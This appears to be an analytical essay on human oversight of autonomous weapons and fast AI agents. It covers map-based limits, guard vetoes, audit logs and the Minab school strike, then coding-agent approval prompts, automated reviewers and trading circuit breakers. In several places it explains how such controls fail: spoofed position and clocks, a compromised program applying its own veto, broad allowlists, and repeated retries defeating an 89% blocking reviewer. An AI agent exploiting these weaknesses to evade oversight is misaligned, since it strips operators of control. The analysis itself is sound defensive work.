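Michael Carey's proposal for the Lieber Institute, published in August 2026, limits weapons mainly by place and time. Each weapon would have certified ratings for how well it carries out each of its programs, such as attacking artillery. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and set a ceiling on how much a weapon with a given rating may do there without a person. Every ceiling would expire at a set time.

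Carey doesn't give a rating scale, so suppose it runs from 1 to 3 and a drone is rated 2 for attacking howitzers. Until 14:00, the commander lets any drone rated 1 or higher attack howitzers without approval over empty fields, but requires a 3 over the village. This drone can therefore attack without approval over the fields, but over the village it needs a person's approval and has to hold fire if it has no link. It changes mode when it crosses a boundary or its clock reaches 14:00, without needing a message. Once its permission runs out, it stays in its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new permission.

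Limits of place and time suit a jammed battlefield because a drone can carry a map, a clock and inertial navigation, which estimates its position from its own measured movements. They also address Carey's objection to relying on program selection alone, which was that a drone can cross very different places in one flight.

Carey doesn't explain what a drone with no link should do in its most restrictive mode. It can't attack, as intended, but it is still armed and in the air with a limited battery. The ICRC would require a weapon to destroy or neutralize itself if people can't supervise it and switch it off. The map would then also have to show where a drone may safely do that.

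### Kill boxes, mines and the Red Cross limits

Carey presents the map as an extension of existing practice. Fillman and DeFore (2022) write in *Kill Box Update 2022* that American planners in South Korea and West Germany created the first kill boxes in the late 1970s. Aircraft used them against enemy ground forces in the 1991 Gulf War, according to ALSA (2008), the American services' shared centre for tactical manuals. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) defines a kill box as a three-dimensional area in which forces may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who established it. Aircraft and ground units that aren't taking part must stay out, and each box has a published start time and duration. By contrast, nobody may fire into a no-fire area or let a weapon's effects reach it, except when headquarters approves a particular mission or,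 in some cases, when an enemy inside attacks friendly forces.

The kill box is a weaker precedent than Carey suggests. It lets a pilot attack without first asking other friendly units, but the pilot still has to judge the target. The Joint Chiefs write that designating a kill box is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". In Carey's low-risk cells, software would make that judgment instead of a pilot.

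Minefields, which Carey also cites, are a closer match because a mine acts without anyone judging its target. The ICRC treats mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and its account of states' attempts to limit them is not encouraging. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. The 1996 landmine rules required fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stay active, but most states soon found these rules too weak. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions includes a limit on number. It exempts a weapon that releases smaller munitions only if the weapon carries fewer than ten, each designed to detect and engage a single object, and meets other conditions.

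For autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants to combine several limits:

- targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars
- a limited duration and area
- a limited scale, including the number of engagements
- use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- effective supervision and timely deactivation wherever feasible, and otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralization

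Carey and the ICRC disagree most about places where civilians are present. Carey would let a weapon with a high enough rating choose targets in a cell that contains a hospital, while the ICRC would keep autonomous weapons out of that cell. The ICRC has the better argument, because testers can measure how often a drone mistakes a combine harvester for a howitzer, but when they certify the drone they can't know who will be standing outside the hospital when it arrives.

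Getting any map of permissions into the machines is also a practical problem. The writers of the first kill-box manual, published in 2005, assumed that the military's digital systems would support the new procedures. Fillman and DeFore found that the systems never did. The Air Force's main planning software still used a 2004 message format with no code for a kill box, and nobody recognized the mistake until 2020. Units could not carry out many of the instructions in the 2014 and 2018 editions with the digital systems they had. A test in 2021 produced a format that worked, but staff still had to track by hand which boxes were open.

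Carey's map would hold far more information than a set of kill boxes, and he expects the right program to change "hour by hour". In past large operations, the orders that list kill boxes may have changed up to 12 times a day at first, or once every two hours. At that rate, a one-hour permission would expire before the next update.

### How many launches before a stop

A limit on number matters most when something has gone wrong and nobody has noticed yet. The number of engagements before a stop can't exceed

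min(M, r × (t_n + t_s))

Here M is the number of weapons available, r is the number the system fires per second, t_n is the time until somebody notices the problem, and t_s is the time the stop then takes to work.

Suppose a fault at the base makes the software treat every object as hostile, including false tracks on the radar. The launchers hold 60 interceptors and fire one per second. The operator notices after 15 seconds, and the order to stop takes another five. By then the system will have launched at most 20 interceptors. The table varies one condition at a time.

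| Change | Weapons available | Rate × time | Most launches before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Four launches per second | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Stop takes effect after one second | 60 | 16 | 16 |
| Nobody notices for 25 minutes | 60 | 1,505 | 60 |
| Launcher pauses after every ten launches | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The time to notice, t_n, is the hardest of these values to estimate, and planners will be tempted to choose a low one. GAO estimated that 7 minutes and 15 seconds passed between the first shots and the fatal ones in the 1991 shooting. The troops took about 25 minutes to identify the engineers as Americans after mistaking them for the enemy. Some soldiers, including members of the squadron commander's crew, had recognized American vehicles before the fatal shots. So t_n lasts until someone who can order a stop knows about the problem, which may be long after the first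 person suspects it.

The pause after ten launches is the most reliable limit in the table because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. It needn't slow down a defence that is working properly, because the operator can release the next ten while the current ten are launching. Launching against all 40 drones in the attack would take four such orders, about ten seconds apart. In ten seconds the operator can't check ten tracks, but may notice that the system is launching at empty sky. The pause wouldn't reliably save a single friendly drone among the 40, because it would have a one-in-four chance of being in the first ten if the targets were engaged in random order.

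A stop can also recall interceptors already in flight, if they still have a link. They take 30 seconds to reach their targets, so a recall that takes effect after 20 seconds would prevent every hit. For a microwave weapon, the formula has to use the number of drones instead of the number of pulses, since one pulse can disable dozens of them.

### How wide a margin the map needs

A limit of place is only as accurate as the drone's estimate of its own position. Inertial navigation drifts because small errors in measuring each movement add up. If the error is at most 1% of the distance flown, a drone that has flown 10 kilometres could be up to 100 metres from its calculated position. To be sure of staying inside its permitted area, it must keep its calculated position at least 100 metres from the edge.

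In a square cell one kilometre across, a 100-metre margin on each side leaves a usable square of 800 by 800 metres, or 64% of the area. If fragments from the warhead can fly 50 metres, the margin grows to 150 metres and the usable share falls to 49%. Carey quotes a Ukrainian commander who describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front in which drones make movement close to suicidal. A drone that had flown 25 kilometres would need a margin of 300 metres, leaving 16% of the cell usable, and after 45 kilometres no usable area would remain.

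These figures treat 1% as the worst case. If it is only a typical error (one standard deviation of a bell curve), a drone at the 100-metre margin would be over the line about 16% of the time. A drone that circles over a cell for ten minutes at 30 metres per second flies 18 kilometres and adds 180 metres to its possible error, so a time limit also helps keep a place limit accurate.

Carey answers that engineers can measure drift, and that nobody should certify a drone to act alone in a cell too small for its error. This deals with ordinary drift, but it means that cells far from the launch point must either be large or require a person's approval. A large cell is more likely to contain something that nobody wanted to hit.

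### A guard that can refuse a command

The map is only a rule for the drone's own software to follow unless something separate can block the command to attack. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, tested such a separate check in a simulation with two drones, one ground vehicle and an intruding drone. Their software needed matching radar and radio detections, a camera confirmation and a supervisor's authorization before it sent a drone to intercept. Each vehicle also had a guard that used its own sensor readings and could block any command that would bring the vehicle too close to an obstacle, tilt it too far, drain its battery too low or take it outside its permitted height range.

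The most important test replaced the drone's steering program with one that flew it at a building and ignored vetoes. When that program was responsible for applying the guard's veto, the drone hit the building in all ten runs, at almost five metres per second. When a separate gate between the program and the autopilot let through only commands the guard had approved, the drone stopped about six metres short in all ten runs. The guard and its limits were the same in both setups, so the difference came entirely from where the veto took effect. The cavalry troops of 1991 had a similar weakness, because the people who were supposed to stay behind the line were also the only ones enforcing it.

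The drones' guard was set to react ten metres from an obstacle because a drone flying at five metres per second needed about four metres to stop. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a drone flying at 30 metres per second would need roughly 140 metres if it braked equally hard. A boundary that a vehicle must not cross therefore needs a margin for stopping as well as for drift.

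Forged information was harder to deal with. When Borghoff and colleagues fed in fake detections of a drone that didn't exist, the software confirmed the threat in every run. It launched a mission whenever the supervisor authorized one, and only then. The guard couldn't stop these missions, since flying safely towards an imaginary target breaks none of its limits. In an earlier version of the software, a fault sent both drones after the same target and they collided. Each guard had only one forward-looking beam to detect obstacles, and the drones approached each other outside these beams.

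The experiment supports the case for an independent veto but provides little evidence about armed swarms. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%. The supervisor was a script, and the guard ran on the same computer as everything else, although the design specifies separate circuits. No guard checked a target, a map cell or a count of engagements. A counter would be easy to add. A map guard would need its own source of position data, because otherwise one false position could mislead both the drone and its guard.

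### People who enter, and enemies who learn the limits

A guard can enforce a boundary perfectly and still let people die if the boundary is wrong. On 23 March 2003, an American controller near Nasiriyah in Iraq cleared two A-10 jets to attack vehicles north of a canal. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle* says the controller believed that only Iraqis were there and didn't know that a company of Marines had crossed as ordered. Eighteen Marines died in the battle. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) reports that enemy fire killed eight and that investigators couldn't determine what killed the other ten. The investigators concluded that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, and blamed communication problems and a changed battle plan.

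A short expiry time reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 12.5 kilometres in 15 minutes, so to guarantee that no car enters a cell in that time, the commander would have to know about every car within 12.5 kilometres of it. Carey concedes that keeping the map right as the battle moves is "the real work", and replies that military staffs already gather this kind of intelligence. They do, but while a staff officer who learns that a company has moved into a cell can warn a pilot by radio, a drone that has lost contact will keep acting on the old map until its permission expires.

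An enemy can also corrupt the drone's estimate of its position or the time. The ICRC lists spoofing (sending false signals) among the dangers of autonomous weapons. Suppose a drone accepts satellite positions only when they are within 100 metres of its inertial estimate. If that estimate is within 100 metres of the true position, a false signal can't put the drone more than 200 metres out, and a wider margin inside the boundary solves the problem. But if the drone also uses satellite positions to correct its inertial estimate, an enemy can move it off course a little at a time.

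Clocks have the same weakness. When Borghoff and colleagues froze a guard's clock at a plausible time, the guard did not detect that its sensors had stopped reporting. A frozen clock in one of Carey's drones would keep a permission from expiring. Carey reasonably relies on the onboard clock to keep working under jamming, but doesn't discuss an enemy tampering with it. Borghoff and colleagues recommend an independent timer on the guard itself.

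Commanders will also have reasons to draw larger cells than they should. A stretch of front 25 kilometres wide and 25 deep contains 625 cells of one square kilometre. If a person needs two minutes to judge each cell, judging them all takes almost 21 hours. If permissions last one hour, keeping them current takes 21 people working without a break. With cells five kilometres across, there are 25, and one person can judge them all in 50 minutes. But one hospital then lowers the ceiling for 25 square kilometres instead of one, and a commander who wants to attack in the rest of the cell has a motive to play down the hospital.

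Carey replies that commanders can choose a cell size that lets a person review each decision properly. That protects the quality of the review, but it makes the coarseness of the map depend on the staff's workload, when it should depend on the danger to people on the ground. Carey also expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome AI-drafted maps, as long as people still make the decision. The person would then be checking a machine's labels again, but with minutes for each cell instead of ten seconds per track, and with fewer cells than targets. That would be an improvement only if the person also has evidence that the machine didn't supply, such as a patrol's report. A higher commander could also cap the total number of engagements regardless of cell size, so that larger cells wouldn't allow more attacks.

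Enemies who learn the boundaries can plan around them, which Carey doesn't address. They can park howitzers in the village because drones need approval there, or move just after a permission expires. At the base, they could send ten cheap decoys to use up the first ten interceptors. The American services restrict distribution of their current kill-box manual, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), but an enemy can learn a lot by watching where drones do and don't attack. Frequent changes to the limits make them harder to learn. Some of this disadvantage is unavoidable, because a limit that protects a village will sometimes protect the guns beside it, as would a careful human gunner who held fire to spare the village.

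### What the commander decides

Under this form of oversight, people decide where a system may act, for how long and how often. They decide this before launch, when they have minutes or hours to consider test results, the drone's expected drift, and reports of where civilians and friendly units are. If they have no recent report about an area, it is sensible to set the lowest limit on attacks there.

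Limits on place, time and number restrict the damage from errors that nobody predicted. A drone with a software fault, a bad label or outdated orders can do only as much damage as its area, its time and its supply of weapons allow. These limits don't prevent the first wrong attack inside the boundary, and a mistake in the map will go unnoticed unless someone compares the map with fresh information.

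How fast people can correct a mistake depends on their link to the weapon. At the base, an operator can stop the launchers within seconds of noticing a problem. With a drone out of contact, a mistake can last until the permission expires, so a commander who allows two hours accepts that a company of Marines might spend almost two hours in a cell where the drone is still allowed to attack. The permission at the base can be much shorter, because the 40 drones arrive within 100 seconds. Five minutes would cover the attack and leave little time for the system to fire at anything that flies in afterwards.

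## Audit after the fact

Limits on place, time and number restrict the harm a mistake can do, but somebody still has to find the mistake before anyone can correct it. Post-hoc audit is meant to do this, and a reviewer can spend a week on a shot that an operator had ten seconds to judge. The review comes too late to stop that shot, and its value depends on what the system recorded and how soon anyone acts on the findings.

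### What to record

Suppose the base's rule for small drones led an interceptor to destroy a friendly drone whose transponder had failed. A useful record of that engagement might contain the following.

| Part of the record | Entry for this engagement |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | Height 150 m, speed 30 m/s, no answer to the identification request |
| Confidence | Small drone, 72% |
| Alternatives considered | Bird, 25%; asking the operator, rejected because every condition was met |
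| Rule and boundary in force | Small-drone rule, switched on at 14:00, expires at 14:05 |
| Timing | Detection 14:01:00, launch 14:01:20, hit 14:01:50 |
| Messages between units | Patrol's warning that its drone was returning, sent 14:01:05, received 14:02:10 |
| Observed effect | Track disappeared; soldiers later found friendly wreckage |

A reviewer can tell from this that the label was right and that the software applied the rule as written. The patrol's warning took 65 seconds to arrive and came 20 seconds after the hit, so the base needs a faster way to pass on such warnings. Without the message times, the reviewer might have blamed the operator or retrained software that was working.

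In his article for the Lieber Institute, Burak Oktenli adds that a record should show when sensors disagreed and whether the software's conclusion switched back and forth before settling. A label that switched six times between "bird" and "drone" deserves less trust than a steady one, even if both end at 72% confidence. In a swarm that divides its targets by auction, the drones' messages also show how a target passed from one drone to another after a person had approved the attack.

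### Showing that nobody changed the record

An officer who fears blame may want to change that 72% to 92%. Software can make such changes visible with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint. The software links the entries by calculating each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint.

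A toy version uses three numbers from the record. It adds each number to the previous fingerprint (starting from zero), squares the sum and keeps the last three digits as the new fingerprint.

| Entry | Number | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if 72 becomes 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 72 | 184 | 464 |
| Second of launch | 20 | 616 | 256 |
| Second of hit | 50 | 556 | 636 |

If the officer changes only the first number, it no longer matches its fingerprint. If the officer recalculates all three fingerprints, the last one becomes 636. Anyone who kept a copy of the original 556 will know that something changed and can find where by comparing earlier copies.

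The copies must therefore be somewhere the officer can't reach. The base could send its latest fingerprint to a higher headquarters every few seconds, and drones could send theirs to each other. The toy version has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger could soon find a false entry with a matching one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10^77. Each of its fingerprints is only 32 bytes, which even a poor link can carry.

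Linked hashes reveal changes made to an entry after the software wrote it, but not whether the entry was false from the start or whether the software left out something important.

### Accurate records of a false picture

Oktenli considers tamper evidence a minimum requirement, and his main warning is about false inputs. If an enemy slowly distorts what a swarm senses over several weeks, the swarm's records will still be orderly and consistent with each other. For example, if false satellite signals shifted every drone's position reading by 300 metres, the logs of 40 drones would all record an attack on an artillery position, although the drones had hit the farm next to it. The 40 matching logs would be no better evidence than one, because all the drones relied on the same signals.

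Oktenli concludes that checking the inputs is a separate duty from keeping the records. Reviewers can check the inputs only with evidence from outside the system, such as satellite images, wreckage or another unit's radar recordings.

Often much of the record is missing as well. An attack drone that hits its target usually destroys its own log. If 30 drones go out without a link and ten come back without attacking, reviewers have complete logs only from the ten that didn't attack. A drone can transmit its record before impact, but not through heavy jamming. Defensive systems are easier to audit because their radar and launch computers normally survive. Even then, if two units' clocks differ by a second, reviewers can't tell from the logs whether an order to cancel arrived half a second before or after the hit.

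It can also take months to learn who was hit. After missiles struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, an Iranian official said that about 40% of the bodies could not be identified at first. The official toll fell from 168 to 156 in April, after DNA tests. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, was still updating its own list in October, when it had named at least 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Parents in Minab knew which children had gone to school that morning, but after a strike on a truck near the front, reviewers may find nobody who can tell them who was in it.

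### How many engagements to check

Reviewers who can't examine every engagement in depth can check a random sample. If they check 300 and find no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% they would have had only a 4.9% chance (0.99 to the power of 300) of finding none. When a sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of engagements checked, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 engagements without an error.

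A limit of 1% still allows up to 100 wrong engagements in 10,000. It is also valid only if reviewers recognize every error they see. If they recognize only half, the limit rises to 2%.

The engagements also have to be independent of each other, which is doubtful when every interceptor runs the same software. If a flaw tends to affect all the engagements in an attack, 300 engagements from eight attacks provide little more evidence than eight observations. Eight attacks without an error show only that the flaw affects fewer than about 31% of attacks.

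The sample may contain too few dangerous situations to show how often the system makes mistakes in them. If a friendly aircraft is nearby in one engagement out of 100, a sample of 300 will contain about three such cases, and three correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of up to 63%. Reviewers should take a separate, larger sample of these cases. They should also sample cases in which the system or its crew held fire, because a review of shots alone would not have included the drone that the crew at Tower 22 ignored.

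Conditions also have to stay the same while reviewers count, and in war they rarely do for long. At the average rate of the Red Sea campaign, American forces needed about nine months to shoot down 300 drones. In that time the enemy may change its drones or the Navy its software, and a substantial change to either means reviewers have to start counting again.

### How many engagements before a correction

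The number of engagements before a correction depends on the rate of engagement and the delay, as it does with an order to stop. Here the delay also includes the time needed to find the cause, agree on a change and get it to everyone who uses the rule. Suppose the base faces one attack by 40 drones every day, launches one interceptor at each drone, and has a fault in its rule that makes 1% of engagements wrong.

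| Delay after the first attack begins | Engagements by then | Expected wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40 | 0.4 |
| 2 days | 80 | 0.8 |
| 40 days | 1,600 | 16 |
| 7 months | About 8,500 | 85 |

Even a five-minute review is too late for the first attack, which is over in 100 seconds. The 40-day row matches the time the Navy originally needed to analyse a Red Sea engagement, and the two-day row matches the time it needed after speeding up the process. If ten bases under similar attack share the rule, all the numbers are ten times as high. The table is somewhat optimistic, because the first wrong engagement comes after two and a half days on average, and until then reviewers may have nothing to investigate.

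### The school in Minab

The American investigation of the Minab strike, which came on the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, has taken more than seven months. The case shows how long an audit can take after very fast targeting, since American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. However, the strike did not involve a swarm, and people had chosen the target in advance.

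The main finding is that the target information was years out of date. The school's site had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next to it, and American databases still listed the site as military. Walls had separated the school from the compound by 2017, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). An analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

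Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said that databases flagged information about possible targets in Iran as badly out of date, and that senior commanders went ahead for "expediency". If both accounts are right, nobody told the commanders that the building was a school, but the warning about out-of-date information gave them reason to check.

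A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building itself was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, a finding the U.S. government rejects. If the mission is right about the aim point, the missiles' records would show a successful strike. The problem Oktenli describes can therefore arise without an enemy, since an outdated database can mislead as thoroughly as a false signal.

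AI's role in the strike is much less clear. American forces used Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to help pick targets in this campaign, and Maven included Anthropic's Claude model. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed analysts and old target lists. They thought the compound had probably been on a list that people compiled long before the war. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have revealed the school.

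By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation were telling Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. Staff had used Maven to do in minutes what used to take hours, and some reportedly expected it to flag outdated information, but it didn't. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

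These accounts are compatible. AI could have sped up the work and given staff false confidence without choosing the school as a target, and no public evidence shows that Maven or Claude proposed it. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" is overstated, because the reported causes also include old imagery and staff cuts. U.S. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

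Establishing who had fired took much less time than explaining why. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and within a week the first two stages of the military's damage assessment also indicated this. Outsiders were almost as fast. ProPublica reports that on 8 March the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Only the United States was known to have Tomahawks in that war.

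The independent investigator submitted a first report in April, and on 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). In October, 229 days after the strike, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers meant to keep the findings from the public until after the November elections. Officials said the work had been nearly complete for months. The findings don't appear to have come out by early December.

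A U.S. official told CNN that part of the delay arose because the failures went back years and needed further examination. But by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, an in-depth review that the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out. The agency has little reason to volunteer for another such review, since its director lost his job after an earlier one contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

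According to Cohen's sources, Central Command also "locked down" what investigators had learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could see it while others were still launching strikes on Iran. That secrecy is harder to excuse than the delay in publishing, because commanders could have warned every targeting team about old imagery within days, without first settling who was to blame.

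### What an audit can and can't repay

Audit can't undo a death, but it can prevent later ones. If the faulty rule at the base stayed in use for 100 days, it would cause about 40 wrong engagements. Correcting it after two days would prevent 39 of them, and correcting it after 40 days would prevent 24. With a seven-month delay, the correction would come after the campaign had ended.

Auditing after the fact works well for errors that are frequent and individually small, such as interceptors launched at friendly drones, but poorly when the first error is a catastrophe. Before Minab, reviewers had no series of minor strikes on schools in Iran to learn from. If the drones in a swarm share a rare flaw, the first failure may involve all of them.

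A review also doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from it. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Three cases can't show how many other mistakes the reviews prevented, but they do show that a military can investigate a strike without fixing its causes.

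The other reply is that people take more care if they expect somebody to check their work. This is plausible, but an audit can deter only people who expect their own work to be audited. Longo warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. At the base, that operator can check only three of 40 tracks. Punishing the operator would do little to make the people who write the rules or maintain the databases more careful. It could also make operators hold fire too often, especially if reviewers examine only wrongful shots. Deterrence would be stronger if the record named whoever approved the rule and switched it on, and if someone outside their chain of command could publish the findings.

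Longo also warns that logs and reviews may show control only on paper. A practical test is to count how many rules, databases or training courses have changed because of past reviews, and to measure how long each change took.

### What the reviewer decides

Reviewers decide whether an engagement was a mistake, what caused it and who should answer for it, and they or their superiors decide what to change. They work hours to months afterwards and may have wreckage, witnesses and the logs of several units, which no operator has during an attack. They are well able to find a condition missing from a rule, a warning that arrives too late, or an operator who approves everything. They are likely to miss a mistake that left no record or witnesses, or a mistake that looks correct because all the evidence comes from the same false source.

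How quickly an error can be corrected depends on what has to change. A commander can switch off a bad rule within seconds of hearing about it, while new software may need weeks of testing. Replacing the systems that supply the information can take years. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the military's target database. The automated replacement was still years behind schedule when the missiles hit the school.

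## What carries over to fast AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code or using other software. Supervising a programming agent is a milder version of the problem at the base. The agent can ask for approval more often than a person can properly consider each request, but a bad approval usually leads to lost money or data rather than deaths. AI companies can also log millions of approvals, so there is much better evidence on how people respond to these requests.

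### Approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness.

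A controlled test is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a practice environment, and people may take more care with their own files. But even if real users refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

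Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience, moving, in military terms, from in the loop to on the loop. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

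Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible because people who interrupt are at least watching the work. But they most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and the figures don't measure how often they would stop something dangerous in time.

OpenAI's agent, Codex, asks for approval only before acting outside preset limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from OpenAI's own use, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the limits and the other 720 would have interrupted a user. A "sizable minority" of internal users had avoided many interruptions by allowing every command that began with "python", and many Claude Code users wrote similar rules. A Python program can do almost anything, so a rule like this approves almost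 everything in advance. Asking for approval too often can therefore leave a system with less oversight than asking rarely.

### Human review when output doubles

Programmers also approve finished work, but in larger pieces. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered them to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. The company reached that target after ten months.

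Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on about 21%, down from about 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the percentages and growth figures start from the same baseline, about nine times as many changes went through with no human review.

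The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the lost review may have caught little, or the harm may take longer to appear, since developers don't reverse a change over a security hole they haven't found. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, which is all their data supports. They studied a single company with unlimited AI budgets.

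*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but below 30% of the changes by "fleet operators", who run many agents at once. The agents don't account for the whole gap, because people reviewed only about 50% of the same operators' changes in early 2024, before the analysis detected any AI-written changes.

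### Permissions and automated approval

An allowlist names the commands an agent may run without asking. It is the closest software equivalent of the rule for the 40 drones. Cursor, another programming tool, offers an allowlist mode for people who want predictable behavior with a few trusted actions. The mode works well while the list is short.

An agent's possible actions are much harder to list than an interceptor's. The base's system chooses from only three responses, whereas an agent that writes programs can invent new actions. The same command can also print the date or delete a customer database. A rule that allows commands by name therefore tends either to block useful work or to permit harmful actions.

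Developers have responded by having a second AI system judge each action. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the commands that the 1,053 testers had seen and missed 116. The testers had refused only six of the missed commands, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Six cases are too few to show much about which commands people notice, but they don't suggest that a tired human is a good backup.

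In OpenAI's example, the automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials and asked the user after the other three. In a separate test with artificial cases, the reviewer denied about 90% of actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted.

Both companies tested their own products and benefit if customers accept fewer interruptions. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users mostly chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The best evidence that the software works beyond its maker's tests comes from Apollo Research, an outside firm that attacked it. After Anthropic strengthened the software, its miss rate across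 Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, and some of the improvement came on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

A reviewer that blocks 89% of dangerous actions gives less protection if the agent can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 11% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30% with three attempts and 90% with 20. Limiting the number of blocked attempts reduces this risk. Anthropic's software returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI's stops the agent after repeated denials.

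Judging actions one at a time can also miss harm that appears only in combination. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that installing software, looking up a password and contacting an outside server can each look ordinary but may together amount to a break-in. It recommends monitoring whole sequences of actions. Approving each of an agent's actions separately can therefore be a poor safeguard even when the reviewer has plenty of time.

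### Limits in automated trading

Software was trading shares faster than people could follow long before AI agents started writing code, and two accidents show what automatic limits can do. On 6 May 2010 a trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. As trading grew more hectic, the algorithm sold faster. It was working exactly as written, but its author had included no condition on price. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index plunged nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value.

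At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Under this mechanism, described by the Institute for Financial Markets in IFM (2011), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. Buyers then returned and prices began to recover, even though the selling algorithm kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Nobody had to find the cause before the pause took effect. The pause may not fully explain the recovery, since it came at the day's lowest price and there is no way to know what would have happened without it.

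The pause covered only the E-Mini, and a second crisis began in individual shares at about the same time. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, afterwards urged regulators to require similar pauses and uniform price limits in the connected markets. In June 2010, U.S. exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares after sharp price moves. Under later circuit-breaker rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading across the whole U.S. stock market for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. Agents that work across several companies' systems pose the same problem, because a limit in one system doesn't stop them in the next.

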